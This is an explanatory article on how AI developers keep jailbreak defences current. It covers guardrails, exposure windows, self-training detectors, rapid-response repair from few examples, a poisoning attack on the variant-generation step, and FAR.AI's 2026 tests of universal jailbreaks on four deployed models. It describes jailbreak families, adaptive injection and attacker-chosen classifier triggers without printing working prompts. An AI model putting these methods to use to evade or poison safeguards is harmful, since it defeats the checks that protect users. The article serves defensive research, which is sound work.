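# Self-updating threat intelligence for AI systems: keeping defences current against new jailbreaks and exploits

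## Jailbreaks, exploits and the work of keeping a defence current

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Defenders base most of their protection against both on attacks they have already seen, so it weakens as attackers find new ones. Self-updating threat intelligence is an attempt to shorten the delay between a new attack and the defence against it, using software that collects new attacks, turns them into protection and deploys it with little human work.

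A blue team defends a system, and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses. Blue teams had decades of practice with exploits before chatbots existed, but they have far less with jailbreaks, and some habits they learned from exploits do not work for jailbreaks.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software flaw

Developers train large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak gets past that training, often using only text. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, sorts the techniques into families. Some disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Others split it into pieces that look harmless, wrap it in fiction, or approach it gradually over a long conversation. In automated versions, a program rewrites the prompt until one wording works.

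Jailbreaks also differ in breadth, from narrow ones that unlock a single behaviour to universal ones that work on a wide range of harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind and says that probably no model can be made fully proof against jailbreaks. A footnote compares this with software, which is never free of flaws either, though its flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

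An old software attack called SQL injection shows why. An attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this at the source by passing text to the database in a way that means it cannot be treated as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

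He doubts that language models will get a fix of that sort. He is writing about prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a CV. A database keeps commands and data separate, but a language model only predicts what comes next in a run of text, so a programmer has no boundary to enforce. Jailbreaks are hard to fix for a similar reason. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that these models' weaknesses are harder to pin down than those of ordinary software because the models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic. No line of code tells the model what to refuse, so no one can correct it. Developers usually retrain the model, or a filter beside it, on examples of the attack.

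Researchers and developers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They report Google's position as being that such fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a fix. Blocking one technique is much less work than removing the weakness behind it, and a developer can block many techniques without getting any closer to removing that weakness.

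Even after a software flaw is fixed at the source, every user still has to install the patch, and Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying it.

### What a guardrail does

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The filter is usually a small classifier model that scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator sets.

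*HE-Guardrail* (2026) explains that a check on the input can reject a hostile request before the main model processes it, but can examine only the request. A check on the output can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but only after the model has written it. An output check may come too late when the model also acts, for example by sending an email or running a command, because, as Hong and colleagues note, it cannot undo an action the system has already taken.

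Many systems supplement the classifier with signatures, which are written rules that match the text or code pattern of a known attack. Signatures are quick to write and their effects are easy to predict, but a reworded attack can slip past them. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Classifiers generalise better, but they also have limits. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) compares AI protection to malware protection, which lowers risk without promising immunity, and reports that detection models often misjudge kinds of attack absent from their training data. Both signatures and classifiers therefore need a steady supply of examples of new attacks.

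### Threat intelligence and the steps of an update

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about attacks, and its conversion into protection. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the standard American guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes raw threat information from intelligence, which someone has analysed and put in context to help others make decisions. It also distinguishes indicators, which are concrete traces such as the address of a hostile server or the subject line of a malicious email, from techniques, which are methods of attack and tend to outlast any one trace. For jailbreaks, the nearest thing to an indicator is the exact wording of a prompt, and the technique is the trick behind the wording.

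An update to a defence goes through much the same steps whether the attack is a jailbreak or an exploit.

To keep a defence current, teams first monitor research papers, security blogs, vulnerability databases, customers' reports and their own logs for new attacks. They add what they keep to an attack library, a collection of attack prompts, strategies or instructions that a defence learns from.

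Then someone has to confirm the report. Before an organisation acts, Johnson and colleagues advise checking whether the information is correct, whether the threat is relevant to the organisation, and what could go wrong if it acts or does nothing. Information from an untrusted source may need independent checking or a test. The obvious test for a jailbreak is to run it against the model. Confirming reports also guards against poisoning, which means feeding false or misleading examples to a system that learns from what it observes. For example, an attacker who gets ordinary customer questions into the attack library could teach a guardrail to block customers.

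Once an attack is confirmed, the team writes a detection rule or creates training data for a classifier. Many security teams still write rules largely by hand. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes translating prose reports into detection rules as a bottleneck and presents AutoSigma, which drafts the rules from the reports. A classifier learns little from one example of an attack, so Swanda and colleagues automatically apply each new technique to a stock of harmful requests, which yields many variants without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

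The team next tests whether the new version catches the attack and whether it blocks harmless requests that the old version let through. They usually release it in stages. A common precaution is shadow mode, in which the new version scores live traffic but blocks nothing, so the team can compare its decisions with the current version's.

The last step, if the update causes problems, is to roll back to the previous version, which the team must therefore have kept. A bad update can do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. Swanda and colleagues cite several cases in which a vendor's own release broke its customers' critical systems, including the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024.

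### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use to the moment a defence that stops it is in service. It has four parts:

exposure window = time to notice + time to confirm + time to build the fix + time to release it

The time to notice a new technique is the hardest to measure, because defenders usually do not see its first use. A successful jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation. Cisco's collection software searches the previous 24 hours of publications every night, so it should pick up a new paper within about a day, but attackers may have used the technique for months before anyone wrote the paper.

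Published figures for the other parts are patchy. Swanda and colleagues say that releasing a new detection model takes several days to weeks, but they give no times for an analyst's review or for writing a signature, although they describe signatures as the fast route. Experiments that report classifier retraining time measure only the building stage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders cannot see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks, and they want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. That would be a real improvement, but timing from when a report arrives still leaves out the time taken to notice the jailbreak.

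Two defences that each advertise "a fix within a day" may leave their users exposed for very different periods, so anyone comparing them needs to know which events mark the start and end of that day for each.

The window can also close in stages. A signature may stop the exact prompt on the first day, while reworded versions keep working until the retrained classifier arrives weeks later. Some attackers will reword the prompt on purpose. An attack designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack, and each one opens a new window.

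### Measuring a defence

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get past the defence. If 30 attempts in 1,000 succeed, the rate is 3%. The rate depends heavily on the test. Hong and colleagues, who ran 20 attacks against 11 models, argue that a rate means little unless it is reported with the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the method of judging the answers.

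One of their results shows how a low attack success rate can mislead. They compared models they ran on their own machines with models they could reach only through a provider's interface. On 20.3% of prompts, the models on their own machines gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the version rewritten by an attack; for the other models the figure was 4.2%. In some cases the model scored well because it could not understand the rewritten request, so a more capable successor might lose that protection.

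The rate also measures success per attempt, while an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the defence wrongly flags. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error in a single score, which falls when a detector misses attacks and when it flags harmless requests. With TP for attacks caught, FP for harmless requests flagged and FN for attacks missed:

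F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect detector scores 1.

Whether a false positive rate of 0.1% is excellent depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Its makers test it on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, then deploy it on a service that receives 5 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is an attack.

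| Invented example | Test set | One day in service |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 4,999,500 |
| Attacks caught | 900 | 450 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are real attacks | 99.9% | about 8% |
| F1 score | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The guardrail is the same in both columns. In service, about eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. If the system blocks automatically, it wrongly refuses 5,000 customers a day. If an analyst spends two minutes on each flag instead, reviewing a day's flags takes about 180 hours. For even half the flags to be real attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

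Operators settle this trade-off differently. Johnson and colleagues observe that some organisations accept occasionally blocking harmless activity, while others value availability so much that they may only monitor a suspected attack. Anthropic chose to block more, setting the Fable 5 filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless.

Small error rates also make updates hard to test. If a new version doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test on 1,000 harmless prompts should show about two false alarms instead of one, which could easily be chance. A test on 100,000 prompts should show about 200 instead of 100, which is much less likely to be chance. Swanda and colleagues stress that the labels have to be at least as good as the detector. A test set cannot measure a false positive rate of 0.1% if more than 0.1% of its "harmless" prompts are mislabelled.

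### How much of the work machines do

Self-updating defences differ mainly in what they leave to people. In some, including Cisco's, software gathers and ranks reports and drafts summaries, while people decide what matters and write or correct the protection. In others, the software finds the attack and prepares the fix, and a person only has to approve it before it takes effect. The most automated systems go from a new attack to a changed defence with no human involved.

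Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, describe a similar scale for AI agents in computer security. Its four levels run from only making recommendations to acting from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The scale is based on how much authority a system has, so two systems built on the same model can be at opposite ends. Across 274 papers, the survey finds that offensive agents have more autonomy than defensive ones, which often need a person's approval before they act.

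Human approval of a new rule can add hours to the exposure window, or days if the queue is long and the attack arrives on a Friday evening. Removing this step ends the delay, but it also removes the reviewer who might have noticed that a report came from an attacker or that the rule would block half the customers. Automated tests then have to catch those mistakes, and they must be good enough to find errors that occur once in thousands of requests.

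## How fast a jailbreak detector goes stale, and how few examples repair it

Automatic updates are worth their risks only if detectors go stale and updating them with little human help improves them. Much of the evidence comes from two experiments. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested one detector on ten months of dated jailbreaks and tried to keep it current using its own labels. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of repairing a defence from a handful of observed attacks and tested how few examples this takes.

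### Building a dated stream of jailbreaks

Researchers need dated attacks to measure how fast a detector goes stale. An AI company's own traffic would be the best source, but privacy restrictions prevent researchers from using it. Piet and colleagues instead built a dataset from public sources, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They included only human-written, universal jailbreaks that work in a single message.

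About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak prompts and voted on whether they worked. Each prompt was a template with a gap for the user's harmful request. The researchers found 76 templates that met their criteria in 188 archived copies of the site. The site recorded votes but not use, so they simulated use from the votes. They assumed that half of users are novices, who pick a template with a probability proportional to its net votes (votes for minus votes against), and that the other half are experienced users, who pick in proportion to how fast a template's votes are rising. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates using these probabilities and filled each gap with a different harmful request.

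The other 900 or so come mainly from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers sorted these largely by hand because the labels were poor. Only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks were universal, and many of the rest were role-play stories written for a single purpose. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. To check these for jailbreaks, the researchers ran every query through a language model and read the 1,200 or so that got a harmful answer. They found 54 more jailbreaks this way.

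Most of the attack stream is therefore a simulation of use, based on popularity. The votes reflect what visitors to one website liked, so they miss any good jailbreak that its finder kept private. The timing also favours the defender. Each template enters the stream on the day it received the most net votes, which the researchers treat as the day it went viral. This leaves out any earlier use, which may have gone on for weeks, when a defence is least likely to be ready. The stream also has less variety than its size suggests. Two of the 76 templates were never drawn, so some 3,000 attacks come from 74 templates, an average of about 40 each.

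### What a frozen detector misses

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data, using labels that people had checked, and did not update it afterwards. The detector was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, which they adapted to sort prompts into jailbreaks and harmless queries. To compare months fairly, they set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless queries (its false positive rate), then counted the jailbreaks it missed.

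Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, averaging 4.2%. It still caught 94.5% at the end, but the misses probably cluster on particular templates, so someone using one of those would get through far more often than 5.5% of the time.

The figures at a 0.1% false positive rate depend on very few queries. That rate allows fewer than 20 false alarms on 19,650 harmless queries, or about two a month if the queries are spread evenly. One or two unusual queries could shift the threshold, and so change the miss rate. The gap is smaller at a 1% false positive rate, where the frozen detector missed 2.5% in the final month.

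Other tests found much steeper falls. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guardrails such as Meta's LlamaGuard blocked as few as 12% of attacks when the jailbreak method was absent from their training data. The fall in the 2023 stream was probably smaller because most of its new templates resembled older ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested this more directly by leaving one type of jailbreak at a time out of a classifier's training data, then testing the classifier on that type. The classifier did almost perfectly on three types that had close relatives in the training data, and worst on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others.

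So a detector's age is only a rough guide to how stale it is. A detector could stay almost as effective for months, then lose most of its protection against one kind of attack in the week that attack appears.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain the detector on them, but labelling all the traffic of a large service costs far too much. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the detector labels its own training data:

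1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. The team adds those prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct.
4. The team trains a new detector on everything collected so far and uses it for the next week.

Self-training uses no human labels after step 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly self-training caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt. The frozen detector caught 95.8%. In the final month, monthly self-training did as well as weekly.

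Training each new detector on the previous one's labels works when attacks change gradually. Last week's detector still recognises most uses of a slightly new template, perhaps with less confidence than before. Those prompts are added to the training set as jailbreaks, so the next detector recognises that template more confidently and can also recognise the next small variation. But if a detector labels a new kind of jailbreak as harmless, the next one is trained to repeat the mistake.

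Piet and colleagues varied the set-up to find where self-training fails. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Set-up | Frozen | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, one month of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 3B model, one week of starting data, weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
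| 3B model, one week of starting data, monthly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| 3B model, one week of starting data, every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month, weekly | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 3B model, training only a final layer, one month, weekly | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The results hardly vary between set-ups with human labels, but with the detector's own labels they depend on a good start, frequent retraining and full training of a large enough model. In four of the six set-ups, self-training did worse than leaving the detector frozen. It did help at a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, where weekly self-training from one week of data caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, against 95.5% for the frozen detector. The self-trained detector that started from one week of data could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

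The researchers repeated only the comparison in the first row, which they ran ten times, and the frozen detector's score there had a margin of error of about two points. They ran everything else once, so a gap of a point or less between a frozen detector and a self-trained one could be chance. The steady fall as retraining becomes less frequent is better evidence than any single figure.

They also tried to save money by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, which seemed most likely to show how attacks were changing. Using only the least certain half cut the catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the frozen detector's rate. The prompts the detector was sure about evidently matter too, because they keep the training set from filling up with doubtful labels.

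Attacks are rarer in real traffic than in the 2023 stream, where about one prompt in six is a jailbreak, and this is a bigger worry for anyone who wants to copy the method. In the invented service where one request in 10,000 was an attack, the guardrail flagged about 450 real attacks and 5,000 harmless requests a day. A detector retrained on those flags would learn to recognise jailbreaks from mostly harmless examples. Its operator could accept only the most confident labels, but that would discard many of the borderline prompts that show how attacks are changing.

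Self-labelling has had mixed results in malware detection, where detectors face the same drift. *SEED* (2026) compared it with labels from security analysts on three collections of malicious and harmless software. Self-labelling did clearly worse on two collections of Android apps, and on one of those its performance fell as the share of labelled data grew. On the third it came close, scoring about 0.78 on unseen samples with 40% of the data labelled, compared with about 0.82 for analysts' labels. Its success on the 2023 jailbreaks may therefore owe a good deal to that particular stream.

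### Finding new jailbreaks by what they do

Piet and colleagues knew that self-training would fail against a sudden change, so they added active monitoring, a method that needs no training and ignores what a jailbreak looks like. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak makes a model answer many different harmful requests.

The monitor starts with any conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool judged the model's answer harmful. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then separates the prompt into a reusable template and the specific request, which it did correctly in 95% of cases. The monitor puts each of ten other harmful requests into the template and sends the results to a small model, Mistral-7B. Each request comes from a different category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If the answers cover at least five categories, the monitor counts the template as a jailbreak.

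Counting the categories of harm a prompt produces as the request inserted into it changes separates universal jailbreaks from other causes of a harmful answer. A long story written to extract one thing tends to produce the same kind of harm whatever request is inserted, so it counts for only one category. An ordinary prompt that slipped past the model's training usually gets refusals when the request changes.

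At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% on the same data. Active monitoring did better against AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that add machine-generated text to a request and do not appear in the 2023 stream. Among attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

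Those last two figures are the most important in the paper for anyone planning to rely on self-training, because a detector that misses about nine in ten attacks of a new type would label the missed attacks harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

Active monitoring works only after the model has answered, so it cannot stop the first use of a jailbreak. It misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, and some very long ones, because they leave Mistral-7B too little room to answer. It also requires that the jailbreak work on the test model as well as the protected one. At 5 million requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 50,000 false alarms daily. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new threats and leaving the blocking to the detector. Combining the two automatically raised the catch rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the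 false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain was small on familiar attacks, and the combination would matter more for unfamiliar ones.

### Repairing a defence from one example

Much of this work builds on a November 2024 proposal by Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a research training programme. They suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class soon after seeing a few examples. They doubted that anyone would soon build a defence that stops every jailbreak, because people had publicly broken some strong defences within hours of release, and a decade of similar research on image recognition had brought little progress.

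They built a benchmark to test how well that could work. It covers six families of attack:

- automated rewriting of a prompt until it succeeds;
- hiding a request inside a writing or coding task;
- persuading the model to add a warning instead of refusing;
- filling the prompt with examples of a model complying;
- leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic;
- encoding the request.

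For each family, the researchers also prepared a variant that they kept out of the defence's training data. The variant of the encoding attack, for example, uses a different code.

The experiment used three separately generated sets of attacks, one to learn from, one to test the known families and one to test the variants. Each set used a different 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not do well just by memorising them. The defence then received between one and 25 successful attacks from each family. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a guardrail called Llama Guard 2 that screened the input.

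To get enough training data, Peng and colleagues generated more examples from the jailbreaks they had observed, a step they call proliferation. They gave a language model an observed jailbreak and a new harmful request, then asked it to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and write a new prompt applying that strategy to the request. They made 1,000 attempts per jailbreak family, which produced roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts. Some were garbled or no longer asked for anything harmful. Cisco's pipeline uses a similar step.

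The multiplied attacks then went, with harmless queries, into five kinds of defence:

| Defence | How it uses the examples |
|---|---|
| Signatures | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks and checks them against harmless queries |
| Guardrail retraining | The team retrains the guardrail on the attacks and an equal number of harmless queries |
| Similarity classifier | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning |
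| Examples in the prompt | The guardrail sees the five most similar known attacks before it judges a new prompt |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a short reminder, which the system adds to the user's prompt |

Retraining the guardrail worked best. After one example from each family, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the known families and 93.6% on the unseen variants across the three models. If 500 of 1,000 attacks in each group had worked before the repair, about 2 from the known families and 32 from the variants would work afterwards.

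Signatures came second on the known families, with a more than fifteenfold cut after one example, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants. The similarity classifier also did noticeably worse on the variants. All five defences generally improved with more examples.

Much of the retrained guardrail's success comes from generating more attempts from the original examples. The attack success rate across known families and variants together was 12% without generated attempts and about 1.3% with 1,000 per family. The researchers kept the training sets the same size by repeating the original examples, so the gain came from variety rather than volume. The quality of the model generating the attempts mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

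All five defences refused more harmless queries than before, and the retrained guardrail added the fewest refusals. Its increase was smallest partly because the researchers reset its threshold after retraining so that it refused about as many training queries as the original had. The harmless queries for training and testing also both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may simply have become better suited to WildChat. An operator whose customers write differently could see more refusals than the benchmark suggests.

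*AdaptiveGuard* supports the main finding with ten jailbreak methods and a different design, which detects prompts unlike its training data and updates the guardrail on them. It blocked every test attack after a median of two updates, half as many as LlamaGuard needed under the same scheme. After adapting, its F1 score on the original data was 85%, against 80% for LlamaGuard, so a guardrail can adapt quickly and still make a fair number of mistakes on ordinary traffic.

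Peng and colleagues measure speed by the number of examples, so these results don't give a repair time in hours. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows one production guardrail through six rounds of updates.

### Whether anyone notices the first attack

Rapid response begins with a known jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if checking every answer before sending it would be too slow or expensive. They suggest that bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and better monitoring would help developers find jailbreaks. They also say that the approach suits threats where each failure does little harm. Blocking later attempts would not prevent a disaster that a single answer is enough to cause.

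The assumption is reasonable for a crude jailbreak that produces an obviously harmful answer. It is weaker when only an expert would recognise the answer as dangerous, or when a request is split into pieces that each look harmless. Automatic judges are also most likely to be wrong in these cases, and active monitoring relies on the same sort of judge.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, work on the noticing step itself. They ask whether a run of attack prompts comes from any known method. Their system reads the protected model's internal representation of each prompt, a list of numbers that the model computes before it answers, and measures how far that is from the typical prompt of each known method. It then converts the distance into a probability-like score:

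p = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as far from the method's typical prompt) / (1 + number of reference prompts)

If a method has 99 reference prompts and the new prompt is farther out than all of them, p is 1/100, which is good evidence that the prompt did not come from that method. The system measures this evidence as −log p and, for each known method, averages it over the last ten prompts. It keeps the smallest average, because one good match is enough to explain the prompts, and raises an alarm when that average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

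This version, called Persist-3, detected 46% of unseen methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 65%, but old evidence can keep affecting its decisions after the attacker changes method. Added to existing guardrails, the two versions raised the share of originally successful attacks sent to stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. The approach needs a series of attack prompts, so someone who used a new method once or twice would probably pass unnoticed.

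*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports better results on an easier test. Its system monitors a safety classifier's scores for changes in their pattern. When the researchers inserted real jailbreaks into a stream at a chosen point, the system detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, after about 33 steps on average. The researchers acknowledge that this does not test attacks that changed naturally over time, and many of the runs reused the same 22 examples.

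Even a large collection of real attacks can leave out the ones that detectors miss. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 32,187 prompt injections from live websites, dated from September 2025 to September 2026, and cites the findings of Piet and colleagues as the reason for dating them. The dates let researchers train a detector on earlier injections and test it on later ones without guessing use from votes. But the researchers found the pages because a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged them, so the data omits any injection that got past both, and a test on it cannot count those injections as misses.

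### Attackers who react to the update

Neither experiment includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector, or at least do not shape their jailbreaks to avoid it. Peng and colleagues run a more realistic test by including unseen variants, but they chose those variants in advance, so nobody saw the repaired guardrail and revised failed attacks against it. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works may be able to design around it.

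Attacks can succeed far more often when they adapt to the target's responses. Chen and colleagues replayed real prompt injections against seven AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as browsing the web. The original wording succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. They then had a program revise each failed injection using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts, and the success rate rose to 31% against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least. These tests measured whether agents obeyed injected instructions, so they don't provide a miss rate for a jailbreak detector. But they suggest that the 93.6% reduction on prepared variants is optimistic for an attacker with time to experiment.

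Attackers can also target the update itself. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the multiplying step, in which the defender's model writes variants of collected jailbreaks. The attacker gets doctored jailbreaks into the collection. Each one still works as a jailbreak, so it passes the defender's check, but the variants the model writes from it are misleading training examples. Because this step turns a few prompts into many, it took only 18 doctored jailbreaks to poison 1% of a training set of 6,000 prompts.

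Some attacks made the retrained classifier block up to 100% of one kind of harmless request chosen by the attacker, such as questions in a particular format, while treating most other requests normally. Others made it let through up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen. An ordinary test set might miss both problems, because the classifier could still do well on requests the attacker had not targeted.

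Huang and colleagues tried two protections. A language model that inspected each submission before multiplication missed about 10% of the doctored jailbreaks and wrongly rejected about 4% of the genuine ones. In another test, they multiplied the submissions with a model trained to resist hidden instructions, and the poisoned classifier's false positive rate on the targeted subject, professional law, fell from 98% to zero. But they tested this protection with fixed attacks and expect an adaptive attacker to do better.

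The researchers say that Anthropic uses the rapid response framework in its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. Their own experiments used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models to write the variants, so the figures do not show how vulnerable Anthropic's system is. A system's vulnerability depends largely on how the company chooses the jailbreaks it learns from, and on whether a person reviews them before a model turns each one into hundreds of variants.

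## Published jailbreaks against four deployed models: the FAR.AI tests of 2026

Piet and colleagues and Peng and colleagues studied defences against unfamiliar attacks. A deployed model can also be vulnerable to published techniques, and then the developer is responsible for the delay, because it could have known about the attack and built a defence. In the summer of 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, tested four leading models for this problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. Hundreds of attacks succeeded against two of the models, and none succeeded against the other two.

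### Building attacks from public techniques

The researchers collected 67 techniques, most from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because developers tend to patch an exact prompt once it circulates widely. So they discarded each prompt's wording, which NIST would call an indicator, kept the underlying technique, and wrote a new version that could be used with any harmful request.

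The techniques do four different jobs:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document that the model has to complete;
- 21 additions make the model more likely to comply, for example by claiming authority or giving it a persona;
- 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image;
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

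An attack consists of one core strategy, any selection of additions, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. That allows more than 100 million combinations, too many to run. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, split evenly across the core strategies. For another 500, one experienced red-teamer chose what to combine with each core strategy, favouring techniques with a good record and leaving out weak ones. The red-teamer did not tune the attacks to any particular model.

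The researchers then tested each attack on requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions that did not state a harmful purpose and half plainly harmful. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72, and those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) counted as universal jailbreaks. An attack had to meet this threshold in only one domain, whereas Piet and colleagues required harmful answers in at least five categories.

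### Judging the answers

Three automated judges scored each answer for whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a successful jailbreak. Gleave explains why in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Older tests often counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer began by agreeing to help, but developers now train some models to answer politely and leave out the dangerous part.

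The FAR.AI team checked the judges against 600 answers it had labelled by hand. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. These misses make the three-quarters rule stricter than it sounds. If they were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score about 61% and would not count. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%.

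The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because ten attacks passed the rule in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. But the counts are probably too low, so a low count in biology is weak evidence of a good defence. Timm and colleagues argue that the undercount does not change the ranking of the models, because the judges' error rates differed too little between them.

The judges also did not check whether the answers were correct, which matters because an attacker gains little from wrong instructions. An earlier study found that some jailbreaks greatly reduce the quality of a model's answers, in some cases by over 90%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this loss shrinks substantially as models become more capable, and that one strong attack causes almost none.

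### What the tests found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the red-teamer's combinations, the shares were 77% and 46%. Costs are a better comparison than the totals, which combine two very different searches and depend on how many attacks the researchers chose to run. Costs also vary within a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cybersecurity alone.

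These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure difficulty rather than price. The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical minimum. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 333. A universal jailbreak may therefore exist among the 100 million combinations, but finding one by random search would probably cost at least $14,000. A better search method might cost much less.

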